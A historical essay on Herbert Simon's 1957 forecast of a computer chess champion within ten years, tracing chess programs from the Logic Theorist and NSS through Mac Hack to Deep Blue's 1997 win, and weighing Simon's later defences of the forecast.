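# Herbert Simon's 1957 forecast of a computer chess champion, and what happened to it

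## The 1957 forecast and the chess program behind it

In November 1957 the American social scientist Herbert Simon forecast, on behalf of himself and his colleague Allen Newell, that a computer would be the world chess champion within ten years. It became one of the best-known forecasts in the history of artificial intelligence. No program had come close to the title by 1967, and IBM's Deep Blue did not beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in a match until 1997.

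Simon (1916–2001) taught at the Carnegie Institute of Technology in Pittsburgh and studied how people in organisations make decisions. Newell (1927–1992) had left graduate school in mathematics for a job at the RAND Corporation, a think tank in California, and moved to Pittsburgh in 1955 to work with Simon. They shared the Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, in 1975, and Simon won the Nobel prize in economics in 1978.

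### The address

Simon made the forecast in a banquet speech in Pittsburgh on 14 November 1957, at the twelfth national meeting of the Operations Research Society of America. Operations research applies mathematics to practical questions of management, such as how to schedule a factory. In the published version, *Heuristic Problem Solving*, Simon and Newell (1958) called the content a joint product and borrowed a line from Genesis, saying that the voice was Jacob's but the hands were Esau's.

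The economics blog Conversable Economist reprints long extracts from Simon's talk. Simon told the society that its methods worked on well-structured problems, which can be stated in numbers and solved by a known procedure. Most executive decisions are not like that. A manager drafting a sick-leave policy, for example, is searching for words, and no formula will produce them. People handle such problems with heuristics, rules of thumb that usually find a good answer without examining every possibility. Simon announced that computers could now do the same.

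He then made four forecasts for the next ten years. The first was that "a digital computer will be the world's chess champion", with an exception in case the rules of chess kept machines out. The second was that a computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem. The third was that a computer would write music in which critics found considerable aesthetic value. The fourth, given in full in Gigerenzer and Goldstein's *Herbert Simon on mind as computer*, was that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs, or of qualitative statements about the characteristics of programs.

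The exception about the rules applies only if chess officials refuse to let a machine play, not if the machine is too weak to win. The rest of the forecast is unusually easy to check, because identifying the chess champion doesn't depend on critics' judgment.

### What the forecast rested on

Simon warned his listeners that working examples were still very few and that he could not lay out the detailed evidence over dinner, but he did list some examples. One program had learned to tell the letter O from A. A manufacturer had a computer that designed small electric motors to customers' specifications, and the ILLIAC computer at the University of Illinois was composing counterpoint. One machine played a decent game of checkers. On chess, he said only that several computers "know the rudiments".

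The most important example was Simon's own program, the Logic Theorist, which he and Newell wrote with the RAND programmer Cliff Shaw. It found proofs for theorems in symbolic logic, but it began as a chess project. Simon (1997) recalls in *Allen Newell*, his memoir of his colleague, that the three set out in 1955 to program a chess machine, switched to geometry "for various technical and accidental reasons", and ended up in logic. By 15 December 1955 they could work through the program by hand, and in the summer of 1956 it ran on RAND's Johnniac computer.

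The program started from the theorem it had to prove and worked backwards towards the axioms. At each stage it compared its current expression with the target and chose a step that reduced the difference. It proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in the second chapter of *Principia Mathematica*, Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell's attempt to derive mathematics from logic. For one of these theorems, it found a shorter proof than theirs.

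A theorem prover could be a basis for a forecast about chess because Simon and Newell believed that logicians and chess masters think in much the same way, searching selectively under the guidance of heuristics. On this view, a program that manages one task is evidence about the other. *Elements of a Theory of Human Problem Solving* (Newell, Shaw and Simon, 1958) presented the approach as psychology, a theory that should predict how a person handles a given task and identify the processes involved. Simon and Newell had found some support for this view in the summer of 1957, a few months before the banquet, when they studied the record of one person thinking aloud over logic problems. They drew from it a general method called means-ends analysis, which finds a difference between the current state and the goal, then applies something that experience has shown to reduce differences of that kind.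 They built their next program, the General Problem Solver, around this method.

Simon based his forecasts on the existing programs and also on "the speed with which research in this field is progressing". Research had moved quickly. Newell committed himself to the work in September 1954, after he heard a talk about a program that recognised letters, and less than two years later he had a machine proving theorems. At that pace, ten more years probably seemed like plenty of time to produce a chess champion.

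Simon used the word "rudiments" but did not estimate how strong the existing programs were, how strong a champion is, or how much programs improved in a year. Without those figures, he had no way to calculate a date. He also gave the same ten years to chess, mathematics, music and psychology. These problems are so different that he probably would not have reached the same figure for all four if he had estimated each one separately.

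### How a chess program chooses a move

A program can build a game tree by listing the legal moves from any position, then the replies to each, then the answers to those replies. A ply is one move by one side, and the branching factor is the average number of moves the program follows from each position. A typical chess position has roughly 30 legal moves, so the tree soon becomes too large for any machine to follow to the end of the game.

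A program therefore stops at some depth and scores the position it has reached with a formula called an evaluation function. It then works back up the tree, assuming that each side picks the move that is best for itself. This procedure is called minimax. A program that ran at Los Alamos in 1956, on a computer named Maniac I, is a nearly pure example of this method. *Chess Playing Programs and the Problem of Complexity* (Newell, Shaw and Simon, 1958, reprinted 1988) describes how the program considered every move to a depth of two moves by each side, and scored the final positions by adding up the pieces and their freedom to move.

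This is brute-force search, and its problem is how quickly the number of lines of play grows. With 30 legal moves at every turn, three moves by each side (six plies) produce 30⁶ = 729 million lines. A machine that scored a thousand positions a second would need more than eight days to choose one move. Each further ply multiplies the work by 30.

Alpha-beta removes much of that work without changing the result. Suppose the program has already found a move for White that keeps the game level. It turns to a second move and finds that Black's first reply wins a knight. It can then reject the second move without checking Black's other replies, because this one reply already makes the move worse than the first.

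How much this saves depends on the order in which the program tries the moves. The saving is greatest when it always tries the strongest move first. To show that White can get at least a certain score, it then needs only one move at each of White's three turns and all 30 replies at each of Black's, which makes 30³, or 27,000, lines. To show that White cannot get more, it needs all of White's moves and one good reply to each, which makes another 27,000. One line belongs to both sets, so the total is 53,999, and the search takes 54 seconds instead of eight days. With the worst ordering, the program saves nothing. The Chessprogramming wiki's *Herbert Simon* credits Newell and Simon with inventing this method, called alpha-beta, and lists John McCarthy, Arthur Samuel and Alexander Brudno as independent inventors.

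The other way to shrink the tree is selective search, in which the program examines only the moves that look promising, as human players do. Claude Shannon of Bell Labs had described both approaches in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950). A program that follows up five moves in each position has only 15,625 lines to examine at six plies, and it can search twelve plies deep while examining a third as many lines as brute force does at six. But selective search depends on the heuristics that decide which moves look promising. If they reject the winning move at the first ply, searching deeper will not recover it. Alpha-beta avoids this risk because it skips only moves that cannot affect the choice.

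Simon and Newell bet on selective search. Given what they believed about human thought, it would have been odd to bet on anything else.

### The distance to the title

Chess does have a good measure of strength. A rating is a number that officials calculate from a player's results against rated opponents, and the standard system takes its name from Arpad Elo, a Hungarian-American physicist and chess master. If D is the opponent's rating minus the player's own, the player's expected score per game is

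E = 1 / (1 + 10^(D/400))

where a win counts as one point and a draw as half. Equal players expect 0.5 each. A player 200 points weaker expects about 0.24, and a player 400 points weaker expects one point in eleven games. At 1,200 points the exponent is 3, so E = 1/1,001, or about one point in a thousand games. That could be a single win, or two draws, and 998 or 999 defeats.

Chess masters are rated about 2200 or higher, and grandmasters 2500 or higher. Bobby Fischer, the American who became world champion in 1972, peaked at 2785. Someone rated 1,200 points below him is a respectable club player, who would beat most people who know the rules but could play Fischer every week for years without winning a game.

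Elo's system arrived a few years after the banquet, but American players in 1957 already had a cruder way to rate chess strength, the Harkness system. No computer had a rating, because a program earns one only by playing rated opponents, and these programs had not done so. To derive a date, a forecaster needed a starting rating and a yearly gain. Simon had neither, and he did not tell his audience so.

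### NSS

Simon, Newell and Shaw returned to chess with a program called NSS, after their initials. They finished it in 1958, after the speech, so at the time of the forecast they had a design and a theory but no record of play by a program of their own.

The design drew on a 1955 paper by Newell, which Simon describes as an outline for a machine that would play "in humanoid fashion". The proposed program would set goals and subgoals, evaluate a position on several scales instead of one, and stop searching once it found a move that was good enough. In NSS, features of the position triggered goals, such as keeping the material balance or controlling the centre of the board, and these goals determined which few moves to consider. The Computer History Museum's *The Minimax Algorithm and Alpha-Beta Pruning* describes NSS as combining search procedures with rules of thumb from well-known chess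 strategy, which reduced the number of moves to explore.

NSS took more than an hour per move on the Johnniac, according to *Computer Chess*, in the programmers' magazine Dr. Dobb's. A common tournament limit is forty moves in two hours, or three minutes a move, so NSS was at least twenty times too slow for tournament play. It also played badly, and critics of the field often mentioned that it had lost to a child.

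Simon thought the critics had missed the point. He conceded that NSS was not a strong player, but said its purpose was to demonstrate that highly selective search, guided by heuristics and goals, could produce intelligent behaviour in a complex task. This is a fair defence of the program, but it offers little support for the forecast. Showing that selective search could work would not show that it was a few years away from beating every human player.

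### Two objections

The first attack in print came from Richard Bellman, a mathematician at RAND, where Newell also worked. Bellman had invented dynamic programming, a method for solving decision problems that unfold in stages. His letter to the journal, *On "Heuristic Problem Solving," by Simon and Newell* (Bellman, 1958), opened with mock advice for anyone who hoped to be honoured as a prophet in his own time. The advice was "Never make negative predictions," which he called the Principle of Optimism.

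Bellman's main complaint was about language. Simon had told the banquet that the world now contained "machines that think, that learn, and that create". Bellman thought it "irresponsible" to use such words of machines without carefully stating what they meant, and Gigerenzer and Goldstein report that he saw a kind of mysticism in it. In their *Reply*, published in the same issue, Simon and Newell (1958) reduced his letter to three charges, that their predictions were incorrect, irresponsible and sensationalist, and answered each in turn. They conceded nothing on the vocabulary, writing that they had offered no special explanations because they meant by these words "exactly what they mean when they denote behavior of humans".

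That answer is consistent with their theory, which was that humans and machines think in the same way. It would not have persuaded Bellman, who was asking them to justify that theory. But the dispute has little bearing on chess, because everyone agrees on what it takes to be champion, whatever "think" means. Accepting Bellman's point about words does not help anyone judge whether a computer would win the title by 1967.

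Hans Berliner was a strong chess player who later won the world correspondence championship and wrote chess programs at Carnegie Mellon, the successor to Simon's institute. In a reminiscence that the Chessprogramming wiki reprints, he says he had seen the articles on the RAND program and laughed at the forecast, "because I knew too much about chess". He saw nothing in the program that resembled the play needed even at master level. It had never played a tournament game, and it showed serious weaknesses against the opponents it did meet. He adds that making such a prediction "was not a very scientific thing to do".

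Berliner supplied the estimate that the speech had left out. He gave the program no numerical rating but placed it below master, and a master is still some 500 points short of a world champion. He judged the program by the moves it made, whereas Simon and Newell had reasoned from a theory of how minds work.

Berliner misdates the forecast to 1956 and places it in Simon's inaugural address as president of the society. The journal's record, printed with Simon and Newell's text, lists a banquet address on 14 November 1957. Simon also gave the year as 1957 when a philosopher of computing asked him by email for the source (Rapaport and Simon 1998, *citation needed for your prediction about chess*). The main article on NSS came out in 1958, so Berliner probably laughed some time after the speech. He wrote the story down after Simon's death in 2001, when the outcome of the forecast was known, so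 some of his certainty may be hindsight. But in 1958 any strong player could already have seen the reasons he gives.

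## Chess programs from Mac Hack to Deep Thought, 1966 to 1989

Simon's ten-year period ended on 14 November 1967. The leading American chess program at the time was Mac Hack, which Richard Greenblatt had begun at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) a year earlier. *Computer Chess and Search*, a survey of the field, describes it as better than every earlier program and most casual players. Its rating was a little below 1500, which was about average for the US Chess Federation and almost 1,300 points below Bobby Fischer's peak.

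### How Mac Hack chose its moves

Greenblatt had played chess since childhood. In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Richard Greenblatt* (2005), he recalls finding a printout on a visit to Stanford University from an older chess program that Alan Kotok and other MIT students had written under John McCarthy. He set up a board, followed the program's analysis and was "horrified by the play".

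As Greenblatt remembers it, the Kotok program searched the four most promising moves at each of the first two plies, then three, then two, and only one at each of the last two. A program's initial estimate of a move is often wrong, and the program can correct it only by searching several moves and comparing the results, which it cannot do when it searches only one. Greenblatt thought the program would have played better if it had searched seven moves at each of two plies and stopped there.

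Richard Greenblatt began his own program in mid-November 1966 and had it playing within weeks, according to CASTAC's *MacHack VI*, which draws on interviews with him. The program's search was still selective but much broader. A plausible-move generator ranked the legal moves in each position, using a running record of which pieces attacked which squares and estimates of who would come out ahead in an exchange. For tournament play, the program searched the top 15 moves at each of the first two plies, nine at each of the next two and seven at the fifth, plus any additional captures.

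Without the extra captures, that makes 15 × 15 × 9 × 9 × 7 = 127,575 lines, compared with 24.3 million if the program searched 30 moves at every ply. The chess blogger billwall, in *MacHack Attack*, puts Mac Hack's speed at about ten positions a second, so it could not have scored even the smaller number in a tournament game. But with perfect move ordering, alpha-beta cuts the 127,575 lines to (15 × 9 × 7) + (15 × 9) − 1 = 1,079, which would take less than two minutes. The ordering was never perfect, and the extra captures added more lines, but the calculation shows how such a slow machine could search five plies.

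Greenblatt had Mac Hack play out any captures before it scored a position. Otherwise, if a line ended with queen takes queen, the program would count an extra queen even if a pawn could recapture. Mac Hack also kept a table of positions it had already searched, so it could look up a score instead of repeating the search when different move orders led to the same position. For example, White can move a knight and then a pawn, or the pawn and then the knight, and reach the same position if Black's replies are the same. According to billwall, no earlier chess program had such a table.

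Move selection remained the weak point. Lawrence Krakauer, who followed many of the games from the MIT laboratory, describes one in *Mac Hack VI competes* (2010) in which Mac Hack could force checkmate by giving up its queen. The plausible-move generator had ranked this move last of all the legal moves. The program found the win only because the move gave check, and Greenblatt had made the program search every check.

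### A year of tournaments

In January 1967 Greenblatt's colleagues took a teletype to a Boston chess club, connected it to the laboratory's computer by telephone, and entered Mac Hack in the Massachusetts Amateur Championship. It lost four games and drew one. The tournament director, Benjamin Landey, wrote in his report that the current programming "makes of the computer a beginner" (reprinted in Chess for All Ages, *That 'History-Making Tournament'*, 2017).

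Mac Hack played in four events in 1967 and, by Bill Wall's count, won three games, lost twelve and drew three. That spring it beat a player rated 1510, becoming the first program to beat a human in a tournament game. Greenblatt remembers more wins, but he was speaking 38 years later. He puts the program's best performance rating in a single event at about 1820, far above its usual level.

Published ratings for Mac Hack range from 1239 to 1529, mostly because they refer to different dates. The federation's magazine, *Chess Life*, printed 1239 in February 1967, 1338 in June and 1493 later in the year. According to billwall, the rating was 1529 at the end of 1968. The Computer History Museum's *Greenblatt, Richard oral history* (2005) gives 1400, and *HITECH Becomes First Computer Senior Master* (1988), a report by the team behind a later program, gives about 1440. Both figures are common, and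 both fall between the ratings for June and late 1967. The 1967 ratings were provisional because they were based on few games. Greenblatt was also changing the program constantly, sometimes overnight between rounds, so at least part of the rise was real improvement.

### Dreyfus and Papert

By then the forecast had a prominent critic at MIT, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus. Near the start of *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, a 1965 paper for RAND, he quoted Simon's four forecasts and hoped that researchers would meet in November 1967 to compare them with reality. He reported that NSS had played five or six poor games, and that in October 1960 it had lost in 35 moves to a ten-year-old novice. Two years before the deadline, he wrote, "Still no chess program can play even amateur chess."

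Dreyfus also accused Simon of misleading people. In 1958, while NSS still had bugs, its developers had written that "only moderate extrapolation" from existing programs would be enough to fulfil their forecasts about theorems and music. Dreyfus said they then kept silent while the program lost. In October 1962 Simon published an article on difficult chess combinations, and Dreyfus charged that it gave the impression "that the chess prediction is almost realized".

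Dreyfus argued that the programs were poor because they lacked an ability that good players have. A good player, he said, first notices the interesting part of the board, through a background awareness he called fringe consciousness, and only then counts out moves. He thought that digital computers could not reproduce this ability, and that chess has too many possibilities for a machine to manage without it. In his view, significant progress would have to wait for "computers of an entirely different sort".

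In 1967 Dreyfus played Mac Hack and lost. As billwall tells it, Dreyfus threatened the program's queen, but Mac Hack kept checking his king until it could attack his king and queen at once and force an exchange. It later checkmated him in the middle of the board. Simon called the game "a real cliffhanger between two woodpushers", meaning weak players. A newsletter for AI researchers printed the moves under Dreyfus's sentence about amateur chess. Dreyfus protested that the sentence was a statement of fact and not a prediction.

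Seymour Papert, the MIT mathematician who had arranged the game, recounts this exchange in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968), a long and angry draft. He denies that Simon's 1962 article announced a chess-playing machine. The article described experiments in which people followed a set of rules to find checkmating combinations, and Simon called the rules a "program" by analogy. Dreyfus had complained that the article played down an important restriction, that the rules relied on continual checks. Papert found the role of checks stated in four places.

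Papert answered the charge of silence with Dreyfus's own evidence. Three pages after making the charge, Dreyfus quotes a February 1963 RAND memo that calls the chess of three programs, including NSS, "mediocre". The memo came out only four months after Simon's article. Papert and Dreyfus both attribute it to Newell, Shaw and Simon, but Dreyfus's bibliography lists it under Newell alone, so it is better evidence of Newell's candour than of Simon's.

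Dreyfus's sentence about amateur chess was fair when he wrote it. Mac Hack did not exist in December 1965, and more than a year later Landey still ranked it with beginners. Later accounts, including billwall's, attribute to Dreyfus the claim that no program could beat a ten-year-old, which is not what he wrote. He was also right that nothing in the record pointed to a champion by 1967. But his defence covers only the sentence about amateur chess. Elsewhere in the paper he clearly did predict that digital computers were near their limit in games like chess, and Mac Hack was early evidence against that prediction.

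Papert has the better case on Simon's honesty, but his defence does not support the forecast, and he concedes that confirming Simon's theory would be "a very far cry from making a champion chess machine". His strongest argument is that Dreyfus had drawn conclusions about all digital computers from the small machines of the 1950s, without asking what a machine with a thousand or a million times the capacity might do.

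A footnote in Dreyfus's paper has held up much better than his prediction. He noted there that programs without heuristics had done at least as well as programs with them wherever anyone had compared the two, and he listed chess among his examples.

### The turn to brute force

Students at Northwestern University wrote the program that overtook Mac Hack. Larry Atkin and Keith Gorlen started it in 1968, and David Slate joined them the next year. Chess Programming Wiki's *Chess (Program)* describes the versions up to Chess 3.6 as selective, with a plausible-move generator like Greenblatt's. In 1973 Slate and Atkin began a complete rewrite, the Chess 4.x series, which examined every legal move to a set depth.

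Alpha-beta made brute force more feasible than it had looked in the 1950s. Greenblatt estimated that an average position has about 36 moves. With good move ordering, alpha-beta multiplies the work for each extra ply by only about six, the square root of 36, so a computer six times as fast can search one ply deeper. Deep Thought, the strongest program of the late 1980s, examined 750,000 positions a second, 75,000 times as many as Mac Hack. That increase in speed allows about six extra plies with alpha-beta, but only about three without it.

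Extra plies matter so much because small tactical errors decide most chess games. Greenblatt stressed how precise the game is: a strong player who loses a pawn for nothing can usually hope for a draw at best. A program that examines every move to eight plies will find any win of a piece that either side can force within that depth. Human players overlook such wins when they are tired or short of time. Deep search also makes up for gaps in the evaluation function. In another of Krakauer's stories, an opponent lured Mac Hack's king into the middle of the board, and the program did nothing to protect it because its evaluation function took no account of king safety. A deeper search would have found the checkmate in time, even with the same evaluation function.

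Selective search gave up this guarantee to look deeper along a few lines, and it had to spend time deciding which moves to drop. People can search selectively because years of play have taught them what to look at. Nobody had written that knowledge down well enough for a program to rely on it, so it was easier to improve a program by using a faster computer. The human-style selection that Simon and Newell had favored was losing to the exhaustive search they had tried to avoid.

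A brute-force program that stops at a fixed depth can make pointless delaying moves that push a loss just beyond the last ply, and then score the position as if it had escaped the loss. Searching deeper reduces the problem but does not remove it.

Most of the ratings below are from the HiTech team's report. The late 1967 figure is from *Chess Life*, and the last is from an article on Deep Thought titled *Gary K.Kasparov*.

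| Date | Program | US rating |
|---|---|---|
| Late 1967 | Mac Hack | 1493 |
| Early 1970s | Early Northwestern versions | about 1600 |
| Late 1970s | Chess 4.6, on a much faster computer | about 1900 |
| Early 1980s | Belle | 2203 |
| October 1985 | HiTech | 2233 |
| July 1988 | HiTech | 2405 (team's estimate) |
| Summer 1990 | Deep Thought | 2552 |

The early Northwestern versions were only about 100 rating points stronger than Mac Hack. A much larger gain came when Chess 4.6 moved to a Cyber 176, one of the fastest computers of its day.

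### Levy's bet

In August 1968, nine months after Simon's deadline, McCarthy lost a friendly game to David Levy, the Scottish champion, at a party in Edinburgh. He then remarked that a program would be able to beat Levy within ten years. According to *The Levy Bet* (Levy and Newborn, 1982), Levy offered to bet £500 against it. McCarthy and Donald Michie, the Edinburgh professor hosting the party, each took half of the bet.

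McCarthy's forecast was much easier to meet than Simon's. Levy became an international master, the title below grandmaster, in 1969 and was never a contender for the world championship. The Computer History Museum's *Levy's Bet* quotes him as saying that until 1977 no program was good enough to be worth a formal match. In August 1978 he beat Chess 4.7 in Toronto, so McCarthy's forecast failed too. Chesspedia's *Levy David Neil Lawrence* gives the score as 3.5–1.5. Levy finally lost a match to Deep Thought, 4–0, in December 1989. According to the Chess Programming Wiki, he was out of practice by then and blundered often.

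### Machines built for chess

In 1980 the computer scientist Edward Fredkin established a three-stage prize for computer chess. According to the Chess Programming Wiki, it offered $5,000 for the first program to reach master strength, $10,000 for an intermediate stage, and $100,000 for the first program to beat a world champion. Deep Blue won the last stage in 1997.

Ken Thompson and Joe Condon of Bell Laboratories won the $5,000 with Belle, a computer they had built solely to play chess. The HiTech team gives Belle's top rating as 2203 and the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory gives 2250, both above the master threshold of 2200. The Computer History Museum's *Endgame* reports that a panel at a computing conference in 1984 still could not agree whether a computer would ever defeat the best human player.

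Hans Berliner, who had laughed at the 1957 forecast, led the HiTech project at Carnegie Mellon. HiTech combined special hardware with circuits that recognised patterns on the board, so it did not test speed alone. In July 1988 it won the Pennsylvania championship outright with 4.5 points out of 5, beating an international master in the last round. Its team thought knowledge mattered too, and blamed the rival program Cray Blitz's poor results against human players on how little chess knowledge it contained. But they also wrote that a machine would probably remain inferior to any class of players who could search deeper than it could.

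HiTech's own results fit that view. In 48 rated games from August 1987, it scored 15–0 against players below master level, 14.5–6.5 against masters and 3–1 against senior masters, who are rated from 2400 to 2499. It scored 1–7 against the top 50 players in the country. The team believed that players above 2500 could still see further ahead than the machine.

Deep Thought, built by a group of Carnegie Mellon students, relied more heavily on speed. Berliner (1989), in *Deep Thought Wins Fredkin Intermediate Prize*, notes that hardware and software bugs spoiled its result at the US Open in August 1988, although it beat a player of about grandmaster strength there. In November it tied for first place with Tony Miles of England at a California tournament that included several grandmasters. In the third round it beat Bent Larsen of Denmark, who had once been among the world's ten best players.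 Feng-hsiung Hsu, one of the builders, announced in AIList Digest (1988) that Larsen was the first grandmaster to lose to a computer in a regular tournament.

The same results earned Deep Thought the $10,000 stage of the Fredkin Prize. According to Hsu, the prize required a performance rating above 2500 over 25 consecutive games, and Deep Thought's was about 2660. But by then it had played only three games against grandmasters and had lost two of them.

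In October 1989 Deep Thought played two games in New York against Garry Kasparov, the world champion, and lost both. Hsu had estimated Kasparov's strength at 2830 to 2860 on the American scale, about 300 points above Deep Thought's rating in the summer of 1990. A player that far behind can expect about 0.15 points a game, so the result was no surprise. By the summer of 1990, three of Deep Thought's builders had joined IBM.

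## Deep Blue's win and Simon's defence of his forecast

### The matches of 1996 and 1997

Deep Thought's builders worked on its successor, Deep Blue, at IBM. In February 1996, in Philadelphia, Deep Blue played six games against Kasparov and won the first. No computer had beaten a reigning champion under tournament conditions before. *Kasparov versus Deep Blue*, by the computer scientists Schaeffer and Plaat, describes how Kasparov then studied the machine's play and found weaknesses in it. He won three of the other five games, drew two, and won the match 4–2.

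The rematch ran from 3 to 11 May 1997 in Manhattan, with $700,000 for the winner and $400,000 for the loser. Kasparov's rating had just reached 2820, his highest yet, and most experts expected him to score at least four points out of six. McDermott (1997), in *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?*, admits that after the first match he told his artificial intelligence class that computers would need many more years to challenge the best humans. Murray Campbell, one of Deep Blue's builders, recalls in Scientific American's *20 Years after Deep Blue* that he thought a drawn match was the most likely result.

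Kasparov won the first game easily. In the second he offered a pawn that he expected any computer to take, but Deep Blue declined it and slowly outplayed him until he resigned. By the next day chess fans on the internet had found that he could have forced a draw. Kasparov began to hint that a human player had helped the machine and demanded printouts of its analysis, which IBM withheld until after the match. In *Mind over Machine*, Hoekenga (2007) finds no real evidence for his suspicion.

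The next three games were draws. In the sixth, Kasparov apparently played two standard opening moves in the wrong order. He resigned after 19 moves and less than an hour, giving Deep Blue the match by 3½–2½.

### Deep Blue's design

Deep Blue ran on an IBM supercomputer with 30 processors, each controlling up to 16 chips built only for chess. *IBM's deep blue chess grandmaster chips* (Hsu, 1999) gives the total as 480 chips. Software on the supercomputer did part of the search and the chips did the rest. Campbell says the 1997 machine examined between 100 and 200 million positions a second, depending on the position. It usually looked 12 to 16 plies ahead, and 40 or more along a few lines.

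The team also added chess knowledge. It hired the grandmaster Joel Benjamin to work full-time from August 1996, and he and other grandmasters played against the machine to find its weaknesses. The team tried to put each weakness into words and correct it, but some could not be corrected because part of the program was built into the chips and was hard to change. A new generation of chips recognised more patterns of pieces than the 1996 version, so the evaluation function could score positions more accurately. The grandmasters also helped to choose the moves in a handmade opening library of about 4,000 positions.

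### Did the forecast come true?

Simon had said that a computer would be the world's chess champion. Deep Blue beat the champion, Kasparov, but never held the title. A 1997 mailing-list post, *Simon and Newell's classic AI predictions*, points out that the match was not for an official title, so Kasparov remained champion. He asked for another match, but IBM refused. Campbell says the team had shown what it wanted to show and was ready to move on to other research.

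It seems fair to count Deep Blue's 1997 win as a late success for Simon's 1957 forecast. On a strict reading, the forecast did not come true that year, but Simon had made an exception for rules that barred computers, and a championship contested only by people fits that exception well enough.

The match is weaker evidence that Deep Blue was the better player. If Kasparov had claimed his draw in the second game and the other results had stayed the same, the match would have ended 3–3.

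The last game ended on 11 May 1997, about 39½ years after the speech on 14 November 1957. Simon had forecast a win within ten years, so Deep Blue's win came about 29½ years after the deadline.

### What Simon said later

Simon was still making bold forecasts as the deadline approached, claiming in 1965 that within twenty years machines would do any job a human could. Pamela McCorduck, in her memoir *This Could Be Important*, mentions this claim alongside the four forecasts of 1957 and asks what drove him to "such farfetched stuff". Taken literally, the claim would cover professional chess and give a date of 1985, but Simon was talking about work in general, not restating his chess forecast. McCorduck, a friend of Simon's, interviewed him in the 1970s for *Machines Who Think*, her history of the field. She says that in that book he explained, "not entirely convincingly", why the 1957 forecasts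 had not soon come true.

In 1983 Simon discussed chess programs in a talk to a business club in New York. Staples (1983), in *Computer intelligence*, reports no new date for a computer champion. Simon used the programs to show how machines and people differ. He said the strongest programs looked at half a million to a million possibilities before a move, while a person probably looks at no more than 100, and a grandmaster looks at the right ones. He also thought people had exaggerated the pace of progress in robotics "a little bit", at least in the short run.

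In these sources, Simon first restated his forecast in March 1991, in a short New York Times interview. It ran beside *Dangerous Thoughts . . . And Machines With Big Ideas*, a review of his autobiography by the sociologist Sherry Turkle (1991). "I still feel good about my prediction," he said. "Only the time frame was a bit short." By then the forecast was more than 23 years overdue, and Kasparov was still beating the best machines.

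Simon was more exact in June 1994, when he told Stewart (1994) in an Omni magazine interview, *Herbert A. Simon*, that he had been "off by a factor of four" and that a computer champion would take 40 years instead of ten. This amounted to a new forecast, for November 1997, and it was right to within six months. It was much easier to make than the first forecast because Deep Thought had already beaten grandmasters and its builders had been at IBM for more than three years. Simon gave no calculation, and "four" may have been just a round number. Still, McDermott's forecast two years later was less accurate, even though he had a whole match to base it on.

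In September 1998, after the match, Simon called the four forecasts "a highly successful exercise in futurology" in an email exchange with a philosopher, published as Rapaport and Simon. He said he would make them again in an equivalent position, for the same reasons, adding in brackets, "Some people never seem to learn."

### His defences

One of Simon's defences, which Gobet recalls in his obituary *Herbert A. Simon (1916–2001)*, was that 30 years instead of ten is "a rather small error factor". But 30 years was the delay, and the whole wait was almost 40 years, as Simon had said in 1994. A factor of four is large for a ten-year forecast. If "ten years" can mean anything from two and a half to 40 years, the forecast covered every date from 1960 to 1997, which is too wide a range for anyone at the banquet to have planned around.

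In the Omni interview, Simon also offered what he called his alibi. He had expected the excitement of the field to bring a huge increase in work on computer chess, "and there wasn't". There is some support for this. Campbell says that Deep Thought was a side project that a few graduate students built with little money, and Hoekenga counts only six people on IBM's team. Simon himself did little to increase the work on computer chess. According to Gobet, he wanted to understand human thought and had no ambition to build strong programs for their own sake.

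Even with more effort, a computer would probably not have become champion by 1967. Mac Hack examined about ten positions a second, and Deep Blue could examine 20 million times as many. If each extra ply multiplies the work by six, as it does with alpha-beta and good move ordering, that speed allows a search about nine plies deeper. A large team in the 1960s could have written a better program, and perhaps built special circuits for it, but it could not have closed that gap. Simon could reply that a good selective program would not have needed so much speed, as he expected in 1957, but no such program had won the title by 1997 either.

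Simon's defence also adds a condition that was not in the forecast. In 1957 the only exception he made was for the rules of chess. He gave the speed of research at the time as a reason for his confidence, so if he misjudged how much work would follow, that was part of the error.

Simon seems to have given a different excuse elsewhere. In 2003 Astrobiology Magazine assembled an imaginary dinner conversation from his past statements, and Michael Vox (2003) copied it to a chess forum in *Article - Deep Blue*. When asked about the missed date, the character of Simon answers that "there was no way to do it" with machines as slow as those of the time. The magazine does not date the remark. If the wording is his, it explains the failure better than the alibi does, but it also means that the forecast could not have come true however hard people worked.

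Simon's other defence was that such predictions were important because they "galvanized the field" towards its goals. Hans Berliner, who discussed the forecast with him in later years, says in the reminiscence on the Chessprogramming wiki that Simon always gave this answer. Simon would compare such predictions to Leonardo da Vinci's drawings of human flight. But Leonardo set no deadline, and a goal can inspire people without one.

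This defence is also hard to reconcile with Simon's alibi that the extra work on chess never came, since a forecast that galvanized the field would have produced that work. Berliner's case doesn't help Simon much, because it was Greenblatt's work on Mac Hack that encouraged him to write a chess program. Simon did encourage people in person, which may have mattered more than the forecast. When Simon met Berliner in 1967, he suggested that Berliner visit Carnegie Mellon, and Berliner enrolled there as a graduate student in 1969.

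### The other three forecasts

Simon told Omni that all his forecasts except the chess one had come true within ten years, although he allowed that people could quibble about the psychology one. But he described the forecasts in terms that were easier to fulfil than those he had used in 1957.

Simon originally forecast that a computer would write music in which critics found considerable aesthetic value. In 1994 he reworded this as "music of aesthetic interest". As evidence, he said he had played recordings of the ILLIAC Suite and the Computer Cantata, both composed with a computer at the University of Illinois, to several professional musicians without telling them what they were hearing. They found the music aesthetically interesting, which met his test.

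Hiding the composer was sensible, since it kept the musicians from marking the music down because a machine wrote it. But Simon mentioned no other pieces for comparison, and "interesting" is weaker praise than "considerable aesthetic value". The bigger problem is that, by the standard he used in 1994, the forecast had come true before he made it. In the speech, which Conversable Economist reprints in part, Simon told the banquet audience that a competent judge already found the ILLIAC's music "aesthetically interesting".

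Simon's mathematical forecast also changed. In 1957 he predicted that a computer would discover and prove an important new theorem. His 1994 version required only that it prove "a significant mathematical theorem", which need not be new, and he did not name one. The Logic Theorist does not count under the original wording, because Whitehead and Russell had already proved the theorems it proved.

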